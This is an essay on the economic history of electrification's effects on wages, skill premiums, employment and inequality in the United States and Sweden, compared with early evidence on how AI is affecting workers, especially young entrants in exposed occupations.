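The best American evidence on wages is Damron's, because cotton mills in North Carolina had to report the highest and lowest daily wages they paid to men and to women. When a mill electrified, pay rose by about 4.5% for its best-paid men and about 3.5% for its best-paid women, relative to mills that did not electrify. Pay for the lowest-paid men and women did not change.

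The best-paid man earned $2.86 a day at a typical mill without electricity and $3.24 at a typical electrified one. Hiring an electrician could have raised the top wage in some mills, since electrical workers earned about $3.00 a day on average in 1916. But the best-paid women also gained, and they were unlikely to be electricians. Damron concludes that electricity made the most skilled workers more valuable while replacing some unskilled work, such as carrying materials.

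Some of the extra pay may have been for harder work. Electrified mills had more spindles per worker, and in the 1920s textile workers complained of the "stretch-out", in which managers made them tend more machines. A weaver who earned 3.5% more for tending many more looms may not have felt better off.

Damron's result fits the theory that electricity favours skilled workers. It doesn't contradict hollowing out, because the mills reported only the top and bottom wages, and pay could have fallen for everyone in between without appearing in these records. Cotton mills are also an unusual place to look for a demand for schooling, because cotton had the lowest share of high-school graduates of any industry in Goldin and Katz's list. The mills' best-paid workers had presumably learned their skills on the job.

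Outside textiles, factories reported their total wage bill, and electrified ones paid about 16% more per worker than others in the same industry and year. Part of this gap could be because electrified factories employed different workers or were better run. The gain is smaller when Damron follows the same factories from 1915 to 1920.

Damron's finding that the lowest-paid workers gained nothing means that those at electrified mills did no better than those elsewhere. It leaves open whether electrification was good or bad for such workers in general, because a mill usually has to pay an unskilled worker whatever other local employers pay. Suppose a town has two mills, both paying sweepers $1.00 a day, and one of them electrifies. It expands, needs more workers and offers $1.10, so the other mill has to match it. Every sweeper in town now earns 10% more, but a comparison of the two mills shows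 no effect. The comparison would also show no effect if the electrified mill laid off its carriers and their competition for other jobs pushed the town's wage down to $0.90.

The best-paid workers were probably harder to replace with someone hired from outside, which would explain why their employer had to share some of the gain with them.

### Why did the poorest gain most in Sweden?

We need to compare whole communities to find out what happened to sweepers in general. *Like moths to a flame* (Jayes, 2025), a doctoral thesis at Lund University, includes such a study, written with Jakob Molinder and Kerstin Enflo. Sweden built a high-voltage power line called the Western Line at the start of the twentieth century, and parishes along it got electricity early. In the 1930 census, which recorded income, education and place of birth, people born in those parishes earned roughly 30% to 45% more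 than comparable people born elsewhere.

People with low incomes and those with only a primary education gained the most, so incomes became more equal within the parishes that electrified early. The study found no increase in unemployment. People moved out of farm labour and into factories and electrical work, and the number of independent farmers rose.

This seems to contradict Damron, who finds that only the best-paid gained. One possible explanation, as in the sweeper example, is that farms have to raise wages when factories compete with them for workers. A comparison of places captures those raises, but a comparison of mills doesn't. The Swedish results are consistent with this explanation, because most of the income gain occurred within broad occupational groups rather than from people moving between them. The gain within groups would include farm labourers whose employers had to match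 a factory's offer, but also those who became more productive because the farm itself had electricity, and the figures don't distinguish the two.

Leaving the farm must explain part of why the poorest did well in Sweden, as when a farmhand doubles his income by taking a job on the line. But most of the gain did not come from people changing occupational groups, so leaving the farm can't be most of the explanation.

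Another difference is that Damron uses daily wages, while the Swedish study uses annual income from the census. A labourer who went from having only seasonal farm work to a steady job could earn 30% more in a year with no rise in daily pay.

Measuring the Swedish gains by birthplace may make them look more equal than they were. Another part of the thesis traces engineers' careers and finds that electrical and mechanical engineers moved about 350 km on average for work. Many of those who worked in the early-electrified parishes had trained at Stockholm's technical university, KTH, or worked in the United States. If an engineer came from another part of Sweden to run a power station, his earnings would not count towards the parish's gains, because he was born elsewhere. There were too few engineers to change the average much, but their gains would have widened the gap.

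The size of the Swedish estimate is a reason for caution. Electrification raised output per worker in North Carolina's cotton mills by about 10%, so it is hard to see how factory motors alone could raise everyone's income by three or four times as much. Electricity may also have helped farms and workshops, or drawn industry away from other parishes. The parishes on the route might have done well anyway, although their residents had similar occupations to people in the other parishes before electrification. Only about 30% of parishes have usable records from the 1930 census so far. Tax rules also determined which incomes the census recorded, so the data are probably least reliable for the poorest people, who matter most to the result.

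Sweden may also have been a special case. Its strong unions are the usual explanation, but incomes rose just as much in parishes with few union members. Local union strength is therefore an unlikely cause, though national wage agreements or politics could still have mattered, since they affected every parish.

### Leaving the farm in America

Looking at whole communities in the United States is a fairer test of whether the country matters. Gaggl, Gray and colleagues (2019) did this in *Does Electricity Drive Structural Transformation?*, which covers counties between 1910 and 1940, when high-voltage lines spread nationwide. Like Fiszbein and colleagues, they used the potential for hydropower to separate the effect of electricity from other reasons a county might have grown.

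Gaggl and colleagues estimate that new power lines raised the share of people working as operatives in the average county by 3.3 percentage points (3.5 in the journal version) and lowered the share of farmers by 2.1 points. They estimate that electrification can explain about half of the national increase in operatives over those thirty years and 18% of the fall in farmers. The national figures are less certain than the county ones because some of the new operatives had probably moved from counties without power.

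Within factories, the growth in operatives looks like a loss of skill because operatives replaced craftsmen, but for the county as a whole it could be an improvement because many of the new operatives would otherwise have worked on farms. This explains much of the apparent conflict between Gray's work on factories and the Swedish study, and it suggests that the results depend at least as much on the comparison chosen as on the country studied.

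Gaggl and colleagues measure jobs, not incomes, so their results don't show that poorer Americans gained as much as poorer Swedes. Electrification was also followed by more independent farmers in Sweden but fewer farmers in the United States, and no choice of method obviously explains this difference. A Swedish labourer who acquired a farm had clearly moved up, but an American farmer who left one for a factory may have been escaping poverty or giving up his independence after a bad harvest. The share of farmers in a county is the same in both cases.

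### Who could take the new jobs?

Women's work changed most outside manufacturing. Fiszbein and colleagues found no significant effect of electrification on the share of women in factory jobs. They contrast this with Vidart's study of the whole American economy, which found that electricity raised the return to education for younger women. According to Damron's summary of that study, more skilled women took paid work because skill paid better. The two results are compatible if the new jobs were mostly in services, as Fiszbein and colleagues suggest. The change was also gradual, because it depended on girls staying in school because they expected better jobs, so a decade-by-decade study of factories could easily miss it.

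Gray's 2012 slides attribute about half of the increase in women's labour force participation between 1880 and 1940 to electricity. The estimate comes from comparing states, and it may be too high because states that electrified early also tended to have growing cities with offices and shops where women could find work. In the cotton mills, where women already made up a large part of the workforce, electrification did not consistently change the ratio of men to women.

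Immigrants may have found it easier to get factory work. Benetti (2025), in *The Social Consequences of Technological Change*, argues that separate motors reduced the need for workers to coordinate closely, so firms could hire people from more varied backgrounds. A shared language would have helped when one shaft started and stopped all the machines in a room.

Black Americans had much less access to the growing kinds of work. Gray, O'Keefe and colleagues find in *Task Inequality and Racial Mobility over the Long Twentieth Century* (2022) that work in the United States moved away from physical and routine tasks well before computers. Yet for most kinds of task, the gap between Black and white workers was large and widening until about 1960. They did not isolate the effect of electricity, but their results give reason to doubt that new jobs were open to everyone who could do them.

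### When electricity cost people their jobs

In most of these studies, electrification changed the kind of work people did without reducing the amount. Fiszbein and colleagues find that, after adjusting for industries' different starting points, electricity created more jobs than it destroyed, though the new jobs paid less on balance. Damron finds no significant change in the number of workers at mills that electrified.

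The clearest exception is the concrete industry in the Great Depression. In *The Labor Market Consequences of Technology Adoption*, Morin studied how cheaper electricity affected concrete producers, using the share of power that came from coal to isolate the effect of the price. Concrete suits the study because it is heavy and sold locally, so a plant can't move to wherever power is cheapest. When electricity became cheaper, producers used more electrical equipment and fewer workers, but their output did not rise. In another version of the paper, Morin regards this as support for the theory that technology can cause unemployment.

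Morin also estimated an elasticity of substitution of 2.2 between electrical machinery and work that requires dexterity. This means that if machinery becomes 1% cheaper relative to such workers, firms use about 2.2% more machinery per worker. Gray, using a quite different method, also found that dexterity was the skill that lost out.

A shortage of customers may explain why concrete producers cut jobs when so many other industries did not. Builders in 1932 were not going to order more concrete just because it had become slightly cheaper to make, so producers were in the position of the chair factory that can't sell its extra chairs and lets 23 people go instead. Morin finds larger effects in counties where the Depression was worse, which is consistent with this explanation. Fiszbein and colleagues, who describe the industry as cement, suggest instead that it cut jobs because a few large firms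 dominated it. In their own data, electricity increased employment where firms were small but not where they were large. However, cement and concrete are different businesses, and the shortage of customers seems a simpler explanation for concrete.

The result is therefore compatible with job growth elsewhere, and it suggests that timing matters a lot for workers. Workers replaced by motors in 1925 lost their jobs when nearby factories were hiring, but by 1932 those factories weren't hiring. Jayes and Benjamin Schneider found a similar pattern when they reviewed 114 studies of technology and job loss before 1980. Electrification and industrial automation displaced workers, often while wages rose for those who adapted, and the harm was greatest for less skilled people in places with few other jobs.

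### What happened to the craftsmen?

Gray, Fiszbein and colleagues and Morin all find that workers with manual skill lost ground, so craftsmen are the group most likely to have lost out from electrification. But none of their figures measures how much the average craftsman lost. The census counts craftsmen each decade, and a fall in their number could mean that older men lost their trade or that young men stopped entering it. Fiszbein and colleagues find fewer apprentices by 1940, which suggests that at least some of the decline came from reduced recruitment, and this does less harm to people already in the trade.

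The best-paid workers in Damron's study could include craftsmen who kept their jobs and did well. Craftsmen who left no longer appear in the mill's records. If a glassblower who had spent ten years learning the trade had to take a job minding a machine, the census would show one fewer craftsman and one more operative. It would show the same change if the glassblower retired and a farmer's son took the machine job at twice what he had earned at home.

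## Why did pay gaps narrow while electricity spread?

The gap between skilled and unskilled pay was smaller in 1950 than in 1910, even though several American studies find that electricity favoured skilled workers. Goldin and Katz found that industries that bought more electricity employed better-educated workers, and in the cotton mills Damron studied, only the best-paid workers gained. Either something else narrowed the gap faster than electricity widened it, or electricity helped low-paid workers in a way that comparisons of factories and industries miss.

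### How far the gaps narrowed

Goldin and Katz (2007), in *The Race between Education and Technology*, follow American pay by education from 1915. National records of pay by schooling begin only in 1940, so for 1915 they use a state census from Iowa. The premium that college graduates earned over people who stopped at high school fell by about 14 log points between 1915 and 1940, and by another 19 in the 1940s. (A log point is close to 1% for small changes. A fall of 33 log points is a fall of 28%.)

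Using wages by occupation for earlier years, they also find that white-collar pay relative to manual pay hardly changed between 1890 and 1910, then fell by about 23% by 1930. In roughly the same twenty years, electric motors rose from 25% to 78% of factory horsepower. Relative pay fell least for newly hired engineers, by about 13%, and most for male clerks, by about 32%. *Extending the Race between Education and Technology* (Autor, Goldin and Katz, 2020) finds that clerks' pay had been rising relative to production workers' pay since the 1820s, so the fall reversed a long trend.

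Top incomes followed a different path. *Income Inequality in the United States, 1913–1998* (Piketty and Saez, 2003) uses tax records to estimate the share of the country's pre-tax income that went to the richest married couples and single adults. The table leaves out capital gains. Its pay multiples are approximate because they combine the 1979 level in Autor and colleagues with the earlier changes in Goldin and Katz.

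| Year | College graduates' pay as a multiple of high-school graduates' | Income share of the top 1% | Income share of the top 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1915 | about 1.9 | 17.6% | no estimate |
| 1920 | no estimate | 14.5% | 38.1% |
| 1928 | no estimate | 19.6% | 46.1% |
| 1940 | about 1.65 | 15.7% | 44.4% |
| 1950 | about 1.4 | 11.4% | 33.9% |

The top 1%'s share of income rose five percentage points between 1920 and 1928, while unit drive was spreading through factories. Much of this was a recovery, since wartime taxes on companies and the slump after the war had cut the incomes of people who owned businesses and shares. The share had been 18% in 1913, so it rose less than two points between then and 1928. Pay for skilled workers probably contributed little to the rise. The share of wages going to the best-paid employees was flat from 1927, when those records begin, until 1940.

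Economists still disagree about how far top income shares fell afterwards. Geloso, Magness and colleagues (2022), in *How Pronounced is the U-Curve?*, argue that Piketty and Saez overstate inequality before 1960, and that the Depression reduced it more than the Second World War did. Part of the dispute is about missing tax returns, because the share of potential taxpayers who filed rarely exceeded a tenth before 1940. Piketty and Saez adjusted for missing married couples using a sample from 1942, when many men were in uniform. Geloso and colleagues used a larger sample from 1941, and their adjustments were about half the size.

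Geloso and Toda (2024), in *Pareto's Limits*, also question how researchers estimate the income at which the top 10% began. Researchers have to estimate it because the tax authorities published only the number of returns and the total income in each bracket. In 1920, 10.9% of potential taxpayers reported at least $2,000, and their average income was 2.15 times that amount. The usual method assumes that this multiple stays the same just above and below the bracket's edge, which puts the start of the top 10% at about $2,100 and their average income at about $4,500. But the multiple varied with income, reaching 2.48 at $5,000. Geloso and Toda's method, which drops the assumption, gives nearly the same figures for the 1920s and 1930s but shows more inequality from the 1940s onwards. The levelling was therefore probably smaller than the table suggests, though few economists doubt that it happened.

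### The race between education and technology

Goldin and Katz explain the falling premium as the result of a race. New technology keeps raising employers' demand for educated workers, while schools keep raising the supply, and the premium falls whenever supply grows faster. Autor and colleagues write this as:

ln(skilled wage / unskilled wage) = (D − ln(skilled supply / unskilled supply)) / σ

D is the relative demand for skilled workers, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between skilled and unskilled workers. If σ is high, employers can easily replace one group with the other, so a change in supply or demand has little effect on relative pay.

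To derive the formula, suppose output is Q = [α(aS)^ρ + (1 − α)(bU)^ρ]^(1/ρ), where S and U are the amounts of skilled and unskilled labour, a and b are how productive technology makes each of them, and α is the share of the work that goes to skilled workers. Suppose also that employers pay each worker what one more worker of that kind would add to output. The ratio of the skilled wage to the unskilled wage is then (α/(1 − α)) × (a/b)^ρ × (S/U)^(ρ − 1). Taking logs and setting σ = 1/(1 − ρ) gives the formula, with D = σ ln(α/(1 − α)) + (σ − 1) ln(a/b). A new technology raises D if it gives more of the work to skilled workers or, when σ is above 1, if it makes them relatively more productive.

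For example, suppose machinists in a town earn twice as much as labourers, and σ is 1.5. Electrification raises D by 0.40. Over the same years, the town trains enough machinists to raise the log of the ratio of machinists to labourers by 0.60.

| What changes | Change in the log pay ratio | Machinist's pay as a multiple of a labourer's |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 2.00 |
| Demand only | 0.40 / 1.5 = +0.27 | 2.61 |
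| Demand and supply | (0.40 − 0.60) / 1.5 = −0.13 | 1.75 |
| Supply only | −0.60 / 1.5 = −0.40 | 1.34 |

Electricity favoured machinists over labourers, even though the ratio of machinists' pay to labourers' pay fell from 2.00 to 1.75. Without electricity, the ratio would have fallen to 1.34.

### Did schooling grow fast enough?

From about 1910, American towns opened public high schools on a large scale, in what historians call the high school movement. High school graduates made up 5.4% of the labour force in 1910 and about 12% in 1930. Their number relative to other workers grew by 31.5 log points between 1890 and 1910, and by 89.9 log points between 1910 and 1930.

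Because the white-collar premium did not change in the first of those periods, Goldin and Katz infer that demand for educated workers also grew by 31.5 log points. Using their estimate of 1.64 for σ, the faster growth of supply after 1910 would have cut the premium by about 36 log points if demand had kept growing at its old rate. The premium fell by only 26, so they conclude that demand must have grown faster than before, by about 16 log points over the twenty years. This is what we would expect if electricity favoured skill.

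The speed-up depends heavily on σ, though, because nobody observes D directly. Goldin and Katz estimated σ from 47 years of data, only four of them before 1963. When they compared high-school graduates with those who had not finished, they got a value of about 2 for the years before 1950. With σ at 2, the extra growth in demand shrinks from 16 log points to 7, and above about 2.3 it disappears. The schooling explanation depends less on σ. Even if σ were 3, the faster growth in supply would explain 19 of the 26 points.

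The timing fits the schooling explanation less well, because graduates entered the workforce gradually, while most of the narrowing happened in the 1910s and the 1940s, around the two world wars. Goldin and Katz accept that union activity and wartime demand for less skilled workers played a part. But they attribute most of the narrowing to schooling because the gaps stayed narrow after those conditions had passed.

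Technology could also have narrowed the gap directly by making office work easier. The economist Paul Douglas wrote in 1926 that white-collar workers' "former monopolistic advantages" were disappearing, and thought office machines were one reason. But Goldin and Katz find that pay fell almost as much in white-collar occupations where the work had changed little.

### Immigration limits

Douglas also pointed to immigration, which the First World War interrupted and Congress then restricted in the 1920s. Immigrants' share of the labour force fell from about 22% in 1910 to 16% in 1930. They were a third as likely as other workers to have finished high school, so fewer arrivals meant fewer competitors for unskilled jobs.

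Goldin and Katz calculate that if the immigrant share had stayed at 22%, the relative supply of high-school graduates would still have grown by 85.2 log points between 1910 and 1930, compared with the actual 89.9. Immigration limits therefore contributed only about a twentieth of the growth.

*People and Machines*, by Lafortune, Lewis and Tessada, reaches a similar conclusion by studying the earlier period of high immigration. It uses differences in where immigrants settled to estimate how manufacturers responded to a larger supply of workers who could not read. Immigration after 1897 raised the relative supply of these workers by 35%, but their relative wages needed to fall by at most 7% for factories to absorb them. Manufacturers adapted by adding machinery more slowly. If such a large inflow widened the pay gap so little, stopping it probably didn't narrow the gap much.

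Both calculations could miss some of the effect of the immigration limits. Goldin and Katz treat immigrants and American-born workers with the same schooling as interchangeable. If immigrants competed mainly for the heaviest labouring jobs, the limits could have raised labourers' pay relative to machine operatives' pay without changing the premium for a diploma much. The limits may also have raised factory wages generally, as David and Wright argue, which would leave the gaps between workers unchanged.

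### Unions, wage controls and taxes

Schooling can't easily explain why the college premium fell by 19 log points in the 1940s. The premium then rose by 8 log points in the 1950s. When Goldin and Katz allow for unusual conditions in 1949, they estimate that those conditions held the premium about 14 log points below the level that supply and long-run demand would imply. That is more than two-fifths of the premium's total fall between 1915 and 1950.

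They suggest several causes. Industrial unions had grown strong, and wartime wage policy still had an effect. Factories had badly needed production workers during the war, and a boom in cars and household appliances kept demand for those workers high afterwards. Autor and colleagues also mention unions, a tight labour market and government pressure. But neither study divides the 14 points among these causes. The estimate is whatever the education race does not explain in one year, so it would include any other influence at the time.

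The best-paid employees' share of all wages also dropped sharply during the war, according to Piketty and Saez, and didn't begin to recover until the late 1960s. They think the drop was too sudden for technology alone to explain. Wage controls could account for it, but not for the two decades without a recovery. They therefore suspect that unions, public policy and ideas about fair pay kept top salaries down, though they stress that they can't prove this.

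Taxes matter more for the incomes of the rich than for the pay of graduates. The top shares are measured before income tax, so a higher tax rate doesn't automatically lower them. Piketty and Saez argue that higher rates lowered them over time by making fortunes harder to rebuild. Suppose the Depression halves a fortune that earns 5% a year, and the owner reinvests everything left after tax. The fortune takes about 16 years to return to its old size if that income is taxed at 10%, and about 47 years if it is taxed at 70%.

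High taxes also give rich people a reason to keep income inside companies, where it doesn't appear on their personal returns. Some of the measured fall may therefore reflect a change in how income was reported. If Geloso and colleagues are right that the Depression reduced inequality more than the war did, wartime tax rises also explain less of the fall.

### Sweden levelled without a war or many graduates

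Incomes in Sweden became more equal after 1920, even though the country stayed out of both world wars and fewer than 2% of its workers had finished upper secondary school in 1930. *Income Inequality and Structural Transformation* (Bengtsson, Molinder and Prado, 2026) reconstructs Swedish incomes from about 232,000 individual tax returns and other records. The top 10% received about half of all income until 1920, then 43% in 1930, 41% in 1940 and 37% in 1950. Taxes on high incomes became steep only in the 1930s and 1940s, after the levelling had begun. Falling income from capital contributed, but inequality in earnings alone fell almost as much as inequality in total income.

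Bengtsson and colleagues credit much of the levelling to the move out of farming, which employed 72% of Swedish workers in 1870 and 23% in 1950. Swedish farming was very unequal. In 1870 a male farm worker earned about 300 kronor a year and a woman about half that, while a farmer with a mid-sized farm earned about 1,250. This contradicts a well-known theory of the economist Simon Kuznets, who assumed that farming was poor but fairly equal and that the move to industry would therefore increase inequality at first.

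In their calculations, most of the fall in inequality came from narrower gaps within the countryside and within towns, and little of it from people moving between the two. But people who leave can also narrow the gaps in the place they left. For example, if a village has 10 farmers earning 1,250 kronor each and 20 labourers earning 300 each, the farmers are a third of the earners and receive 68% of the income. If 15 labourers leave for a factory, the farmers become two-thirds of the earners and receive 89%. The village's Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0 to 1, falls from 0.34 to 0.23, though nobody who stayed earns any more than before.

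The move out of farming can't be the whole explanation. By 1900, farming's share of workers had already fallen to 58%, but inequality had fallen only slightly, so something else must have changed around 1920. Bengtsson and colleagues find that workers' wages grew at least as fast as owners' incomes, and they cite research showing that unions were raising manual workers' pay by the 1930s at the latest. They describe their work as an accounting of the fall in inequality and don't claim to have found its underlying causes.

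The gains went mainly to the middle of the income distribution. The poorest half's share of income did not rise, though their average income grew about fivefold between 1870 and 1950, in line with everyone else's. This can be consistent with the finding in Jayes's thesis that people on low incomes gained most in parishes that got electricity early. Many people in the poorest half had little or no paid work, and industrial, building and transport workers made up more than half of the middle group, so a farmhand who took a factory job could have left the poorest half.

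### Electricity and strikes

Electricity may have helped Swedish workers by strengthening their bargaining position. In *More Power to the People*, Molinder, Karlsson and Enflo (2021) compared strikes in 2,470 parishes before and after the grid arrived. They focused on 192 parishes along the Western Line, which linked two large hydroelectric plants. These parishes had not had significantly more strikes than others before the line was built.

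Access to the line raised the number of strikes by about 11% and the number of workers on strike by about 42%. Most of the extra strikes were for higher wages, and few were against pay cuts or layoffs. Only two strikes in the national record from 1891 to 1920 might have been attempts to block new technology. Strikes increased in parishes that already had a lot of industry, but did not increase significantly among farm workers, whose jobs were disappearing.

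Workers strike for more pay when they expect to win, and electricity improved their chances in two ways. The labour force in the connected parishes grew by about 11%, which suggests that employers were hiring. Employers who had invested in electrical machinery also lost more when it stood idle. The strikes show that workers asked for a share of the gains, but Molinder and colleagues did not measure pay, so we can't tell from their study how much workers got.

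The strikes are compatible with the finding in Jayes's thesis that income gains did not depend on local union strength. Employers competing for workers would have had to raise pay even where there was no union, and the metalworkers had won a nationwide collective agreement in 1905. The strikes may have affected when workers got raises more than whether they got them.

### How much of the narrowing was due to electricity?

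Electricity probably caused none of the narrowing in the pay gap between educated and less educated Americans, and may have slowed it. If electricity caused all the extra growth in demand for educated workers after 1910, the white-collar premium would have fallen by 36 log points without it, instead of 26. If σ is 2, the difference is only about 3 or 4 points. The true effect is probably even smaller, since offices and shops were also hiring more educated people for reasons that had little to do with electricity.

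High pay for educated workers may have persuaded families to keep their children at school, but that pay was already high in the 1890s, when factories had hardly any electric motors. At most, electricity helped narrow pay gaps indirectly, by keeping schooling worthwhile as the number of graduates grew.

The strongest argument that electrification narrowed pay gaps is that it drew people out of badly paid farm work, which makes incomes more equal even if graduates' pay relative to everyone else's stays the same. But the estimate by Gaggl and colleagues implies that electrification explains only a minority of the movement out of farm work in the United States.

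In Sweden the share may have been larger, but nobody has measured it for the whole country. Molinder and colleagues find that by 1910, when the Western Line had been running for only a few years, access to it had lowered the share of people in farming by 2.3 percentage points. Farming's share of Swedish workers fell by 49 points between 1870 and 1950, including 14 points before 1900, when the grid did not yet exist.

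## Is AI changing the value of skill in the same way?

After 1900, American men of all ages moved quickly into manufacturing occupations, and relative pay there rose little. After 1980, relative pay in the occupations that gained from computers and communications technology rose within ten years, but relative employment grew only after 2000, almost entirely because young people entered these occupations. Adão, Beraja and Pandalai-Nayar (2024), in *Fast and Slow Technological Transitions*, attribute much of the difference to skill specificity, which is how far the skills a new technology rewards differ from those most workers already have. A farmhand could learn to mind a machine in weeks or months, but a truck driver of 45 could not become a systems analyst in that time.

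### Two transitions compared

Adão and colleagues measure each occupation's exposure to a new technology by the industries its workers were in when the technology arrived. For 1900, exposure is the share of an occupation's workers who were in manufacturing, so machinists and toolmakers score high. For 1980, it depends on how much its workers' industries spent on computing and communications, so scientists and managers score high. They then follow the number of men in each occupation for about forty years.

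| | Manufacturing, from 1900 | Computing, from 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| When employment in exposed occupations grew | By 1920 | After 2000 |
| Size of the shift over forty years | About twice as large | About half as large |
| Relative pay | Rose little up to 1930 | Rose in the 1980s, then faded after 2000 |
| How much more men under 30 responded than older men | 21% | 124% |

Pay rose long before employment did, which suggests that employers wanted these workers early on and couldn't find enough of them. If firms had simply been slow to adopt computers, pay and employment would both have risen late.

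The measure for 1900 captures electricity along with everything else that was changing in manufacturing, including the assembly line and wartime orders. Adão and colleagues get similar results when they score industries by electricity use, but industries that used a lot of it were often modernising in other ways too. The evidence on early pay is thinner. Because they have no census figures on income before 1940, they rely on average pay in manufacturing and can't compare pay across occupations. Their figures also don't show what happened to craftsmen whose trades were disappearing.

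### How skill specificity slows a transition

Adão and colleagues measure how different two jobs are by dividing each into manual, routine and cognitive work. The distance from the first job to the second is the sum of x × ln(x/y) over the three kinds of work, where x is the share of the first job that each kind makes up and y is its share of the second. Identical jobs have a distance of zero. Suppose a farmhand's work is 70% manual, 20% routine and 10% cognitive, a machine operative's is 60%, 30% and 10%, and a programmer's is 10%, 20% and 70%. The distance from farmhand to operative is 0.03, and from farmhand to programmer it is 1.17.

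Occupations more exposed to computing were further from other work, but those more exposed to manufacturing were not. The researchers lacked earlier data, so they used modern ratings for the jobs of 1900. They therefore assume that jobs that needed relatively more thinking in 1980 also did in 1900.

Their model explains how distance affects speed. When demand for one kind of worker suddenly rises, the immediate change in that group's relative pay, in logs, is:

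change in relative pay = D / (θ + η)

D is how much relative demand would rise if pay stayed the same, θ is how strongly employers cut back as pay rises, and η is how readily existing workers switch jobs when pay rises. Strong skill specificity means a low η. This model resembles the race between education and technology, except that supply here responds to pay. The table uses a D of 60 log points and the researchers' usual θ of 3.

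| | Nobody can switch (η = 0) | Many can switch (η = 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rise in relative pay | 20 log points | 10 log points |
| Immediate rise in relative employment | 0 | 30 log points |

In the first column, employment grows only as young people train for the better-paid jobs. In the model, new entrants replace one worker in 36 each year, so adjustment is slow and later generations get most of the gains. Adão and colleagues calculate that raising η from 0 to 3 would cut the welfare loss from this slow adjustment by about a third.

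Adão and colleagues leave open which pattern AI will follow. In Chicago Booth's *Which Workers Will Benefit from AI?*, Adão says the answer depends on whether AI complements skills that many people already have or skills that only a small part of the workforce has.

AI takes less skill to use than earlier computers did because it accepts instructions in ordinary language. A 55-year-old accountant can now ask for software by describing it. But people who can use AI may still be unable to move into the jobs that grow because of it. *Workforce in motion* (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026), a report from the consultancy McKinsey, estimates that about 11 million Americans in declining occupations may need to change jobs over the next decade, and that only about one in seven of them could do so with little or no retraining. Roughly 85% of the growing jobs require a credential or certificate,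 so part of the barrier is licensing rather than skill, and governments could lower it. The estimate is a projection and covers other kinds of automation as well as AI.

### Novices gained most in the early experiments

The first workplace experiments with AI suggested that it would narrow the gaps between workers. In 2023 the economists Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang gave 453 professionals short writing tasks and let half of them use ChatGPT. Those with ChatGPT finished about 40% faster and did better work, and the weaker writers gained most. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied about 5,000 customer-support agents whose employer gave them an AI assistant. With the assistant, agents resolved about 15% more problems an hour. The least skilled gained roughly twice as much as the average, while the best hardly gained at all. The assistant had learned from past conversations,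 so it was probably passing on what the best agents already knew.

Later results were more mixed. When Nicholas Otis and colleagues gave small-business owners in Kenya an AI adviser, those who had been doing well improved and those who had been struggling did worse. A support agent gets a suggested reply to a specific question, but a business owner has to judge what to ask and which advice to follow. In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of workers in exposed occupations to official pay records and found almost no effect on pay or hours two years after ChatGPT's release. All these studies covered models much weaker than today's, so they are weak evidence of how large the gains are now.

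AI can also make novices more productive without making them more likely to be hired. Suppose a support centre has to answer 3,000 questions a day. It has 45 experienced agents, who answer 40 each, and 40 new ones, who answer 30 each. With AI, the experienced agents answer 42 and the new ones 39. If the centre keeps all its experienced agents, it needs only 29 new ones. It could let experienced staff go instead, since new agents cost less, but the easiest way to shrink is not to replace people who leave. If lower costs brought in 15% more questions, the centre would need all 40 new agents again.

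### Fewer young people in exposed jobs

American payroll records suggest that something like this is happening to young workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) follows between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month at firms that use the payroll company ADP. It divides occupations into five groups by exposure to AI, meaning how much of the work a language model could do or speed up.

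From November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, to June 2026, the number of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and rose by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed jobs was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other jobs (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). A year earlier, the shortfall was 15%. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and there is no sign of widespread job loss across the economy.

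Employers have cut back mostly by hiring fewer people. Young workers in jobs exposed to AI were no more likely than before to leave or lose them, and base pay did not diverge. Employment fell in occupations where people mainly use AI to do tasks for them, but was flat or rising where they mainly use it to help with their own work.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim to have shown that AI caused any of this. The table shows how far employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell behind that in the least exposed fifth, after allowing for other influences. It covers a slightly different group of firms from the 19% figure.

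| What the comparison allows for | Gap |
|---|---|
| Nothing else | 18 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 18 points |
| Working from home | 15 points |
| Share of graduates in the occupation | 9 points |
| All three | 8 points, too uncertain to rule out zero |

Interest rates are a common alternative explanation, because they rose sharply in 2022 and made firms more cautious about hiring. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, accept that rates affect total employment but find them a poor explanation for the extra fall in entry-level hiring. The gap has also kept widening long after rates peaked.

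The education result is harder to interpret. If employers have too many graduates for reasons unrelated to AI, the real effect of AI may be half the headline figure or less. But AI is best at the kind of work graduates do, so controlling for education may also remove part of AI's effect. A general hiring freeze would also hurt jobs exposed to AI more, because many of them need a degree, so more of their workers start at 22. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find a similar gap in jobs that don't need a degree, which counts against this explanation. National surveys show a smaller gap than the ADP records, which over-represent large firms and exposed occupations.

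*Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a working paper from the US Census Bureau, reports that new graduates with the most exposed degrees were 5 percentage points less likely to be employed at first, and that their earnings were 13% lower, partly because more of them went into lower-paying sectors. This can fit with the steady pay in the ADP records, because a computing graduate who takes a job in a shop earns less than a programmer even if programmers' pay hasn't changed.

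Entry-level jobs may also be getting harder to get. In the view of the consultancy PwC, employers are changing the requirements for these jobs in ways that young applicants can't meet (reported in Lichtenberg, 2026, *Entry-level work didn't disappear, PwC finds with 'seniorization.'*).

### Does AI fit either pattern?

So far AI fits neither of the two earlier patterns. In both, young people moved into the growing occupations at least as readily as older workers. With AI, young people are losing ground in exposed occupations while experienced workers are not. The comparison isn't exact, because Adão and colleagues studied occupations where demand for workers was growing, and demand may be falling in many of the occupations exposed to AI.

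Occupations where AI mainly helps people are a closer match. There, Brynjolfsson and colleagues find slightly faster job growth for workers over 40, the reverse of what happened with computers. They suggest that AI replaces knowledge that people can write down and teach, but makes judgement from practice more valuable. If so, skill specificity is low for a lawyer with twenty years' experience and high for a new law graduate, who can't get that experience without a job.

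### White-collar jobs and the college premium

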